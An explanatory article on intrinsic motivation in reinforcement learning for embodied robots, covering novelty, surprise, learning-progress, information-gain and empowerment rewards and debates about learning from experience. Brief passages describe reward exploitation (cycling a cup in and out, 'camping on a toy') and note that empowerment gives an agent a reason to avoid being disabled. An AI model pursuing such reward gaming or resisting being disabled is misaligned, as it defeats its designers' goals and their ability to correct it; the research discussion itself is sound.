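# Intrinsic motivation and autonomous exploration in embodied learning systems, and the goals they would pursue

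## Embodiment, intrinsic motivation and exploration explained

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does maths homework out of interest, while a classmate does it for the grade. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have borrowed the term for systems that earn reward for novelty, learning or control over their surroundings, and not only for tasks that people set. Curiosity is the best-known form. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) called intrinsic motivation the causal mechanism for spontaneous exploration, and linked roboticists' interest in it to the idea that it drives open-ended development in humans. Such a system gathers some of its own experience, and if it has a robot body, it does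 so by moving among people and their belongings.

### The loop of reinforcement learning

Most such systems use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For example, a household robot with a camera, wheels and an arm might have the job of putting dirty cups in the dishwasher. The robot observes a cup on the dining table through its camera, then acts by driving over and closing its gripper. A reward function, which is a rule written by its engineers, scores the result, say +1 if a cup reaches the dishwasher, −5 if a cup breaks and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, the learned rule by which the robot chooses actions, so that actions that tend to lead to high rewards become more likely. The loop repeats with a new camera image.

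The algorithm tries to raise the total over time, usually with a discount on rewards that come late:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cup that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as one that arrives now. Driving across an otherwise empty room earns no immediate reward but can still be the best action if a cup lies at the other end. Some robots also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, and can use it to compare plans before they move.

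The reward function defines the task completely, so anything its designers forget to include also affects which behavior is optimal. If it gives +1 for every cup that enters the dishwasher and no penalty for taking one out, the best policy may be to move a single cup in and out all day.

After a week the robot has a reliable routine at the dining table. There may be more cups in the study, where it has never been. Going there takes time it could spend on cups it can already find, but if it stays, it will never learn whether the study has more. This is the dilemma of exploration and exploitation, which has no general solution. The crudest remedy is to have the robot take a random action every so often. Autonomous exploration is more directed because the robot chooses what experience to gather, for instance by driving to the study because its predictions about that room are poor.

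### Where the data come from

A model that learns only from human-curated data (text, images, demonstrations or ratings that people produced or selected) works through a fixed set of examples, and its predictions don't change what it sees next. Collecting such data for robots takes a lot of labor. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that fifty people on three continents needed twelve months to record DROID, a dataset of 76,000 robot movements totaling about 350 hours.

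The cup robot's next data depend on what it has just done. If it turns left in the hall, it gets pictures of the kitchen, and if it never opens the cupboard, it learns nothing about cupboards. Its mistakes also put it in places no demonstrator showed it. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) reported this problem with a small arm they had built and trained on human demonstrations to put a cube in a tray. Run by itself, the skill worked the first time. In unattended practice it failed five times out of five, because each attempt began wherever the previous one had ended, while every demonstration had begun from the same home pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts fixed the problem.

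The contrast is less clear in current systems. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model produces the attempts but people choose the problems. And a robot can act competently on knowledge that came from curated data. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an early evaluation in which, without task-specific training, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra outperformed trained robot policies on many benchmarks. Acting in the world, learning from the results and choosing what to learn from are separate abilities, and a machine may have one without the others.

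### What counts as a body, and what a body adds

In the narrow sense, an embodied system has a physical body with sensors, motors and a location in physical space. In the broad sense, a body is any medium for acting. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci et al., 2026) uses the broad sense, which includes wheels, a gripper, a voice and a software interface. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also includes simulated systems, provided they sense and act in a feedback loop with their surroundings. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) counts an avatar on a screen as embodied, but not an agent that exists only on the web and has no visual form. A program that edits files and reads the results is therefore embodied under one definition but not another. It seems safest to reserve "embodied" without a qualifier for systems with physical bodies, and to say so whenever a simulated robot or a software agent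 is embodied only in the broad sense.

Embodiment can also come in degrees. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) ties it to how far the world can alter the agent's own sensors, actuators and policy. A program playing an ordinary video game is at the low end, because nothing in the game can damage its camera. A simulated creature that must find some resource to keep its eyesight is more embodied, and living organisms are the most embodied.

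A machine that learns by trying things needs more resources when it has a physical body, most obviously time. In simulation, with thousands of copies practising in parallel, a four-legged robot can learn to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes. A physical robot has only one body and must practise in real time. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded the resources their robot arm used as it alternately put a cube in a tray and took it out again, so that nobody had to reset the scene. In its first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, six of eleven attempts succeeded, and the failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of movement. Towards the end, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it. The program that chose the next attempt would have kept ordering 48-second tries, because its rule ignored the resources they used. Telrandhe and Sharma propose scoring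 each attempt by the skill gained, minus a weighted sum of seconds, joint travel and calls for human help. They have not yet tested that rule on the arm. The arm's policies also stayed fixed during these sessions, so the figures show the resources used in practice but not the benefit gained from it.

Exploration can also wear out a robot. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot for reinforcement-learning research, warns that motors, gearboxes and structural parts must withstand the random movements that current algorithms make while exploring. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes another such platform, whose robot has a high-current reflex separate from what the agent learns, and suggests adding reflexes to other robots so that a learning agent cannot damage them. Bodies also change with use. Motors heat up and voltage sags under load, so the same command produces a weaker movement in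 the afternoon than in the morning. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test on simulated manipulation tasks that disturbed only hardware and setup, such as camera mounting and the strength of the motors' response. At the highest severity, the pooled success rate of eight robot models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

A body also has needs. The cup robot must recharge, so a designer may build in a homeostatic drive (a drive to keep an internal quantity, such as battery charge, near a set level). A robot that learns by trial and error can also do permanent damage, whereas a coding agent that breaks a program can usually restore an earlier version. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure irreversibility by the time and energy it takes to undo a change. For example, it is easy to put the lid back on a glass jar, but not to reassemble the jar after it shatters.

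### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward is given for a task or outcome that someone outside the agent specified, such as putting cups in the dishwasher. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning, predictions or control, whatever the task. The cup robot might earn a bonus, for example, whenever its camera shows something its world model failed to predict. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines extrinsic reward as independent of what the agent has experienced before, so a cup that earns +1 on Monday still earns +1 on Friday. The intrinsic bonus for opening a cupboard, however, shrinks as the robot learns what is inside, so the most rewarding action keeps changing.

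The same survey distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivation by why the agent acts, regardless of where the reward signal arises. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) classes hunger as extrinsic, even though it arises inside the body, because it directs behaviour towards a material resource. A low-battery signal is extrinsic for the same reason. Engineers write the robot's curiosity bonus, just as they write the +1 for a cup, but they do not list the things the robot will become curious about.

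Many systems combine a task reward with an intrinsic bonus. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the two, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 setting the balance. If nearly all the weight is on the task of tidying cups, the robot tidies them with an occasional detour. If nearly all of it is on the bonus, the robot tidies only while it is still learning from doing so.

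### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Curiosity can be either, and the behaviour may look the same. Suppose the robot earns reward only for collecting cups and estimates a one-in-five chance that the study holds four of them. Looking there yields 0.8 cups on average. If the robot could have collected half a cup elsewhere in the same time, it should still go, because it gains 0.3 cups on average. Decision theorists call this surplus the value of information, the expected improvement in later decisions minus what the robot gives up to find out. Once the robot knows where the cups are, exploring no longer has a surplus and it should stop.

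A robot rewarded for learning itself would open the same study door on the same afternoon as a robot that explores only to complete its task, but it would keep opening doors after the last cup was clean. To tell the two apart, an observer has to make the information useless for any task and see whether the robot keeps exploring. A terminal interest in learning also creates instrumental goals, most obviously keeping the battery charged, since a robot with a flat battery can't learn.

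The goal a robot learns can also differ from the reward used to shape its policy, because the policy may come to track something that was only correlated with reward during training. If every cup in the training house was white, the robot may have learned to collect white things.

### Levels of autonomy

Van Lier and colleagues sort autonomous robots by how much they decide for themselves. At the lower end, people set the goal and the robot finds a way to reach it, as with the cup robot described so far. A more autonomous robot invents sub-goals. It might practise opening the dishwasher door while holding a cup, without being told to, because the skill will help with its assigned task. At the top they place open-ended learning, in which the robot continually acquires skills and knowledge without a fixed list of tasks. It chooses what to learn, and might spend a morning studying how curtains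 move.

Autotelic agents set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how this changes the reinforcement learning loop. The agent observes its situation, draws a goal from a space of possible goals, acts, and stores what happened. It then relabels some of those memories with other goals, so a failed attempt to stack two cups can teach it to lay them side by side. It computes its own reward for each goal and updates its policy. It also revises the goals, the rule for rewarding them and the way it picks the next one. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that a robot that obeys spoken instructions, however varied, is not autotelic, because its goals still come from someone else.

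Even at the top level, people still choose the robot's overall task. *Acceptable Misalignment* gives the robot "the meta-task of learning as much as possible" and sets aside the freedom to choose final goals as a mark of full, human autonomy. This scale also doesn't measure how much work people hand over. Grid Robotics imagines household robots that progress from a single movement to running breakfast as a standing job, but a robot could do that job for years without ever deciding what to learn.

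### Three separate questions

Discussions of curious machines tend to run together three things that are worth asking one at a time:

1. Would such a system seek experience beyond the data that people select for it?
2. What goals would follow?
3. Can people keep those goals within limits they approve?

Knowing that a robot will explore on its own doesn't tell us what it will pursue or whether engineers can keep it from doing harm. If the cup robot gets a bonus for mispredicted images and is left alone for an afternoon, it will probably wander away from the dining table. That would show that this particular robot explores, but not what it will go after. It might stack the cups, follow the cat, or push crockery off the table, which produces many unfamiliar images quickly. To predict which, an engineer needs to know the house, the robot's body and what it has already learned, as well as the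 bonus. If the robot does start breaking cups, the engineers can add a penalty, lock the cupboard or install a reflex that stops the arm, but they have to test whether any of these keeps working as the robot continues to explore. A robot without curiosity can also do damage by carrying out a badly written task.

Another difficulty with the question about limits is deciding whose approval counts. Van Lier and colleagues argue that no method can fully align an autonomous robot with human values, partly because people disagree about those values and change them. They would have designers ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. In their view, it is acceptable only if the possible harm has credible limits, the decision to tolerate it is publicly justifiable, with attention to who bears the risk, and the judgement stays open to revision.

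The evidence is of several kinds. Arguments about what capable learners would do are only as good as their premises, and theorems are exact but apply to idealised agents. Simulations show what curious programs do in designed worlds. Experiments on physical robots add friction and breakage, and they run more slowly. Animals and children are also curious, but their bodies evolved rather than being engineered. Language-model agents explore through software after training on vast amounts of human text. Design proposals and tests of safeguards bear most directly on the question about limits, though a proposal is only a plan until someone builds it.

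## How intrinsic rewards are calculated and what each one favours

When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$, a program calculates an intrinsic reward $r$ for that step using information about the robot, such as a tally of where it has been or the latest errors of its world model. The learning algorithm receives $r$ at the same point in the learning loop as the +1 for a cup and treats it the same way.

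Most proposed intrinsic rewards belong to one of five families. Novelty, surprise, learning progress and information gain concern what the robot has seen or knows, while empowerment concerns what it can do. Several of the formulas use bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a certain event carries none.

### Novelty

The oldest trick is to count visits:

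$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

$N(s')$ is the number of times the robot has visited the new state, including this visit, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit to the study earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A robot that maximises this bonus spreads its time over every state it can reach.

Counting works for a board game but not for a camera, which hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice. Every count would stay at 1. Random network distillation, the method of *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), replaces the tally with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and it converts each image into a meaningless list of numbers. The other trains on the images the robot has seen and tries to reproduce that list. The reward is its error:

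$$r = \lVert \hat{f}(s') - f(s') \rVert^2$$

The error is large for unfamiliar kinds of image and shrinks with repetition, so it acts as a soft visit count.

A novelty bonus does not depend on whether there is anything to learn, so forty identical floor tiles earn as much as forty different drawers. Belikov's research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) traces a less obvious problem to normalisation. If a program rescales novelty scores against the latest batch of episodes, and those episodes become more alike, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain. The robot then keeps earning full-sized bonuses while it covers less and less ground.

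### Surprise and the noisy TV

A designer can also reward the world model's mistakes. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the formula to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who developed the first formal methods for artificial curiosity:

$$r = \lVert \hat{s}' - s' \rVert$$

The world model predicts the next state $\hat{s}'$, the robot acts, and the program sets the reward to the distance between the prediction and the actual next state $s'$. It then trains the model on the new observation. If the model gives probabilities, the program can use $-\log_2 p(s' \mid s, a)$ as the reward instead. Both rewards favour whatever the model predicts worst, which at first might be the contents of closed cupboards or the movements of a cat. If everything in the house followed learnable rules, the model would learn to predict each thing and the robot would move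 on to another.

Now suppose a screen in the kitchen shows one of eight images, chosen at random at every step. The best possible model gives each image a probability of 1/8, so the robot receives $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits of surprise per step, forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Tossing a coin would earn the robot only 1 bit per step, and a screen with 256 images would earn it 8, so it would prefer the 256-image screen to the eight-image screen, and either screen to the coin. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) states that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition (its average surprise), and the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy.

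Prediction error can stay high even when its source is not truly random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists four causes of prediction error: too few examples, randomness, a model that lacks information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best available model. More experience reliably reduces only the error from the first cause. For a robot with a small world model, the shadows of leaves on a wall may be as hard to predict as television static.

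One remedy is to measure surprise only in things the robot can influence. Engineers train a network to predict, from the images before and after a step, which action the robot took. The features that help with this prediction describe what the robot controls and leave out things like a screen on the far wall. Belikov counts this among the "easy workarounds". It fails, however, when the robot can change the channel. The 2018 study tested the thought experiment by putting a TV in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites that test as evidence that the features offer no protection against noise the agent causes. This seems a serious weakness for a robot with an arm, since it can shake a cutlery drawer or pour out a bag of rice.

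### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's other 1991 proposal was to reward the improvement in a prediction:

$$r = e_t - e_{t+1}$$

Here $e_t$ is the model's error on a transition and $e_{t+1}$ is its error on the same transition after one training step. Suppose a toy sits next to the kitchen screen. Like the screen, it has eight pictures, but which one appears depends on how the robot turns the handle, by a rule the robot can learn. The figures below are invented and give average bits per step in each practice session.

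| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: surprise | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Screen: progress since last session | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy: surprise | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy: progress since last session | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for surprise prefers the screen from the second session onwards. A robot rewarded for progress gets nothing from the screen, while its reward from the toy peaks in session 4 and then ends. Each session's progress is the difference between two neighbouring surprise figures, so the toy's progress adds up to exactly 3 bits, the surprise it started with. A toy can therefore give this robot only a finite amount of reward, and the robot has to find another toy when that runs out.

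*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) extends the idea to any discovery that helps the agent predict or compress its data better, and proposes it as an explanation of science, art, music and humour. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) builds the idea into Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a mechanism meant to give robots something like a child's attraction to novel situations.

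Measuring progress is harder than it looks from the table. Suppose a simple predictor starts with a count of one for each of eight images and adds one each time an image appears. When the first image appears on the random screen, its probability rises from 1/8 to 2/9, and the program records 0.83 bits of progress. It would record the same amount for the first image from a toy that always shows that image. The false progress on the random screen shrinks as the counts grow, but a neural network that keeps adjusting to its latest example can keep producing it. Comparing average errors over two periods, as in the table, gives a steadier measure but delays the reward.

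The formula also counts only the current transition. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a model can get worse at things it learned earlier without any loss of reward. A robot that forgets the toy while it studies the cupboard could return to the toy and earn the same 3 bits again. The robot also earns almost nothing at first from a subject with a slow start (0.1 bits in the toy's second session), so a robot that gives up quickly may stop just before the reward rises.

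Bhaskara and Wang start instead from the improvement over everything the agent has ever seen. If the program adds this up over the agent's whole life without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains for each experience is the model's error at the time minus the error that the finished model will make on it. Nobody knows the second number in advance, so a separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the level $\hat{e}_\infty$ at which the error will settle:

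$$r = e_t - \hat{e}_\infty$$

The reward for the screen is 3 − 3 = 0. The reward for the toy starts at 3 − 0 = 3 and falls as the robot learns. Schmidhuber's two formulas are special cases of this one, with the floor set to zero for plain surprise and to the error after one training step for one-step progress.

They compared these rewards in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and in the other half the pattern changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for surprise had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half, about what it would get by predicting mid-grey everywhere. The error was 5.59 with visit counts, 2.94 with one-step progress and 1.86 with the critic. Random network distillation had an error of 2.22 when its input was the agent's position but 6.84 when its input was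 the pixels, because the random patterns always looked new. Wandering at random gave an error of 2.35, lower than one-step progress. Wandering does unusually well in a grid without walls, so the ranking may not carry over to a house, but one-step progress was clearly a poor guide here even though it avoids random noise in principle.

### Information gain

The rewards so far look back at what the robot has just experienced. Information gain can be calculated before the robot moves:

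$$r(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid h, o)\,\big\|\,p(z \mid h)\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is whatever the robot is uncertain about, $h$ is its history so far and $o$ is an observation that action $a$ might bring. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum P \log_2 (P/Q)$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical. For each possible observation, the program works out what the robot would believe afterwards and measures how far that is from its present belief. It then averages these divergences, weighted by each observation's probability. If the robot thinks a cupboard is as likely to be locked as not, trying the handle is worth 1 bit. If it is already 99% sure, trying the handle is worth 0.08 bits.

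The kitchen screen shows how this differs from surprise. Suppose the robot thinks the screen is equally likely to be random or to be broken and stuck on one of its eight images. The first look is worth 1.5 bits on average, because it rules out seven of the eight ways of being stuck. The second is worth 0.72 bits. If the second image differs from the first, the screen must be random, and every later look is worth nothing even though it still carries 3 bits of surprise. Belikov gives the identity behind this:

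$$H(O \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(O \mid z, h)\big] + I(O; Z \mid h)$$

The left side is the robot's expected surprise. The first term on the right is the noise that would remain even if the robot knew $z$, and the second is the information gain. For the first look at the screen, the equation is 3 = 1.5 + 1.5.

A robot with this reward behaves rather like an experimenter. Statisticians have long worked on the same calculation, which they call optimal experiment design (*Receding Horizon Curiosity*, 2019). *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a 2016 method that applied it to neural networks by rewarding actions that greatly change the agent's model of how its environment works. Exact belief updates are impractical for a model with millions of weights, so programs approximate them. Some train several world models and treat disagreement between them as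 a sign that there is something to learn, which multiplies the computation needed. Learning progress, the drop in prediction error, takes less computation, and Belikov presents it as an approximation to the change in beliefs about the model's parameters.

The reward depends on what the designer includes in $z$. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. If $z$ covers only lasting facts, such as whether the die is biased, throwing it soon stops yielding reward. If $z$ also includes which face is up now, every throw yields $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, no matter how many came before, and the noisy-TV problem returns. The designer can't simply leave out temporary facts, because a robot that tidies cups needs to track where the cups are now.

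### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce their subject with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is an attempt to put a number on this preference for having options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it in 2005 as an alternative to designing and adjusting a separate utility function for every case. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) they described it as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism. The formula is

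$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\big]$$

The bracket is the variety of outcomes minus the variety that remains once the action is known. Communications engineers call the maximum a channel capacity, the most information that a noisy line can carry reliably. In this case the robot's actions are the message sent and its later sensor readings are the message received. The calculation has three steps:

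1. List every sequence of actions of a chosen length $n$.
2. Use the world model to predict the sensor readings at the end of each sequence.
3. Find the mix of sequences for which the readings reveal most about which one the robot chose. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal weights, raises the weight of sequences whose results stand out from the average, and repeats until the weights settle.

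If nothing is random, the third step reduces to counting the distinct end states and taking the logarithm. For example, a robot on a grid that can move in four directions or stay put has 25 possible two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell. In the open, it can reach 13 cells: its own, four one step away and eight two steps away. Its empowerment is therefore $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. Against a wall it can reach 9 cells (3.17 bits), and in a corner 6 (2.58 bits). If its motors are disabled, all 25 sequences end in the same cell and its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. In the original maze example, which Salge and colleagues reproduce, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 reachable cells to about 46.

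Empowerment measures only the variety that the robot can both control and sense. A screen that changes at random contributes 0 bits. A remote control that selects any of eight channels contributes 3 bits, while a button that only scrambles the picture contributes less than 1, however varied the results. In one grid world with a box that the agent could push, empowerment was higher near the box if the agent could perceive it, and the same at every position if it could not.

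An agent that maximises empowerment stays out of corners and keeps its battery charged. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example of a state that the agent can never leave, which scores zero at every horizon. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so the agent has a reason to avoid being disabled even though no one programmed that goal separately. Maximising empowerment can also lead an agent to seek tools. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), Ji, Levine and colleagues built a grid world where a key opens closed-off areas, and their agent fetched the key and then went to the middle of the space it had opened up. They distinguish potential empowerment, the control an agent could exert from where it is, from effective empowerment, the control its present behaviour does exert. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs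 to a peak with many trails and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails.

Empowerment can't replace curiosity. Salge and colleagues say it isn't designed for exploration, because it ranks states whose local dynamics the agent already knows. A robot driven only by empowerment has no reason to look behind the study door if it has plenty of options on a familiar rug. It also won't go somewhere useful that leaves it few options, such as a narrow pantry full of dirty cups.

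Empowerment also depends on the horizon. Belikov describes a device with two buttons and a light that depends on whether two consecutive presses differed. A single press changes nothing the robot can see, so one-step empowerment is 0 bits, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Longer horizons take more computation, since ten steps with five actions make nearly ten million sequences. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every state from every other, all states score the same and the measure no longer guides the agent. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

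To avoid the enumeration, many programs reward the agent for actions that a second network can identify from their results:

$$r = \log_2 q(a \mid s, s') - \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

The reward is $\log_2 q - \log_2 \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability with which the policy chose the action and $q$ is the probability the network assigns to that action given the states before and after it. If the robot picks among four directions at random and each leads to a different cell, it earns $0 - (-2) = 2$ bits. If it is stuck, the states don't reveal which direction it chose, so $q$ is also 1/4 and the reward is 0. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment. If the motors accept any force, however, an agent can raise its reward by making larger movements, so designers have to limit the range of forces. Because a switch with many positions is easy to control and each setting is easy to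 recognise, the agent may also settle beside one and flip it indefinitely, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy".

### How the rewards might offset one another

An agent that seeks surprise is drawn to noise and gains nothing from a familiar switch, while the opposite is true of an agent that seeks empowerment. Belikov argues that such objectives are complementary and that more capable systems may need several at once. One of his examples comes from skill discovery, a method related to empowerment that rewards an agent for learning skills that a second network can tell apart by the states they visit. An agent that starts in the middle of a disc can earn this reward by taking a tiny step in a different direction for each skill. Adding a novelty bonus for distance from earlier states would push the agent outwards.

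Adding rewards together does not always help. If a designer gives surprise and learning progress equal weight, the random screen still gives 3 bits per step indefinitely. The toy in the table never gives more than 3 in total and gives nothing after session 7. A reward that subtracts the noise, as the critic does, addresses the problem of the screen directly. Belikov also warns that an agent can exhaust or exploit any fixed combination by cycling through a limited set of behaviours that score well. In his view, open-ended learning also needs a supply of new challenges, for example from competing agents.

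He doubts that any change inside the agent will cure camping, and looks to scarcity instead. In his proposed simulation, every action uses energy, and low energy weakens and disturbs the agent's movements:

$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\epsilon$$

As the energy level $e$ falls, the strength $m$ shrinks and the tremor $\sigma$ grows; $\epsilon$ is random noise. A tired agent has less control, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to find food even though eating isn't rewarded directly. Homeostatic rewards, by contrast, reward the energy level itself. Other agents might interrupt camping too, by disturbing the toy or competing for it, but they can also divide the toys between them. Two agents that answer each other predictably can also use each other as toys, earning 3 bits per exchange with eight possible messages while accomplishing nothing.

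Scarcity would interrupt the camping, but it might not change what the agent prefers, because a well-fed agent can go straight back to its switch, and a household robot may have a charger in the next room. In September 2026, before he had any results, Belikov published the design of an experiment that would test this. Predators and prey would share a world containing a controllable toy, a noisy TV and a channel for messages. He would record how long agents spend on toys, how much ground they cover and how low their energy falls before they seek food. Repeating the runs without energy affecting movement would show whether hunger caused the behaviour he recorded.

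### What each reward would make an agent want

In this table, "want" refers to the situations that keep the reward high, though a trained policy may end up pursuing something else.

| Reward | What the agent would want | When the reward runs out | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | To reach states it has rarely or never visited | When everything within reach is familiar | Values static and trivial variation as much as useful discoveries |
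| Surprise | To be where its predictions fail | Never, if there is a source of noise nearby | Stares at the noisy TV, or makes its own noise |
| Learning progress | To practise whatever it is getting better at | When it has mastered everything it can learn | Drops subjects with a slow start, and mistakes noisy measurements for progress |
| Information gain | To make observations that settle open questions | When it is sure of everything the designer included in $z$ | Throws dice for ever if $z$ includes passing facts |
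| Empowerment | To keep many reliable options open, with a charged battery and tools to hand | Never, as long as it keeps those options | Camps on a controllable toy and ignores the unknown |

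## Arguments over whether capable learners would be curious and what they would want

Designers can build a robot without a curiosity bonus. But some researchers argue that machines can't get much more capable unless they gather their own experience, in which case designers will have to make them explore somehow. Others think a capable machine would investigate its surroundings even if it weren't curious. What such a machine would want depends a good deal on which view is right.

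### The argument that human data will run out

The best-known argument for moving beyond human data is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver helped build Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They also argue that copying people can't produce knowledge that no person has yet, such as a new theorem.

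Human ratings also limit how good a model can become. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the model learns to write recipes that look good to the expert. It can discover good recipes that the expert would have rejected if people eat the cakes and report how they taste. Silver and Sutton call this feedback a grounded reward because it measures the result of an action.

They also imagine a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits. A model trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained them by God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, but a model that only imitated its own period would have kept that period's explanations.

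They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, as evidence that machines can learn from experience. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its attempts.

A robot can't practise nearly that fast. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm moved for about 40 seconds per attempt, so a single arm would need roughly 127 years to make a hundred million attempts. Silver and Sutton accept this limit and see it as a possible safety benefit, since the time physical trials take may slow self-improvement. They also admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

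Silver and Sutton's proposal does not require curiosity as a goal. The many rewards they suggest come from events in the world and include exam results, profit, hunger, likes, energy consumption and power. They would let users steer the choice of reward, a proposal that has its own critics. An agent that maximised any of these rewards would have to explore, but only as far as exploring increased its reward. They list curiosity among the older techniques for making agents explore, which they would like researchers to revisit.

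### Agents that pose their own problems

Sutton's own design goes further, because the agent sets some of its own problems. He calls it OaK, for options and knowledge, where an option is a learned skill with its own stopping point. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, which appears in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he describes an agent whose parts all keep learning, with a separately tuned learning rate for every weight. Amii is the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. For the cup robot, OaK would work roughly like this:

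1. The robot builds a new feature out of existing ones, for example "the dishwasher door is open".
2. It ranks its features and turns a highly ranked one into a sub-problem, in this case getting the door open.
3. It learns an option that solves the sub-problem.
4. It learns a model of the option, such as how long opening the door takes and where the robot ends up.
5. It plans with that model, so it can treat "open the door" as one step and not as hundreds of motor commands.
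6. It keeps a record of how useful each feature, option and model has been, and prunes the collection.

These steps run in parallel with ordinary learning from reward. The robot practises on the dishwasher door without being told to, but the main reward still comes from outside. What it practises depends on the ranking in the second step. If the robot ranks features by how much they help it earn reward, it works on doors because doors help with cups. If the ranking also favoured new features, the robot would be partly curious. OaK is still a plan. Sutton estimated in 2025 that some parts depended on better continual learning, while others had plenty of ideas behind them but no specific proposal.

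Sutton's criticism of language models became blunter in 2026. In June he argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Jin (2026) reported in *强化学习之父* ("The Father of Reinforcement Learning") that Sutton, speaking at the World AI Conference in July, called current systems very useful but said that they have no goals and pass on human knowledge without being able to discover any.

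Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed gave a more general reason in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. That seems right for household robots, whose motors wear out and whose owners move the furniture. But it is an argument for continual learning and not necessarily for curiosity, since a robot could keep updating its predictions while going only where its tasks require.

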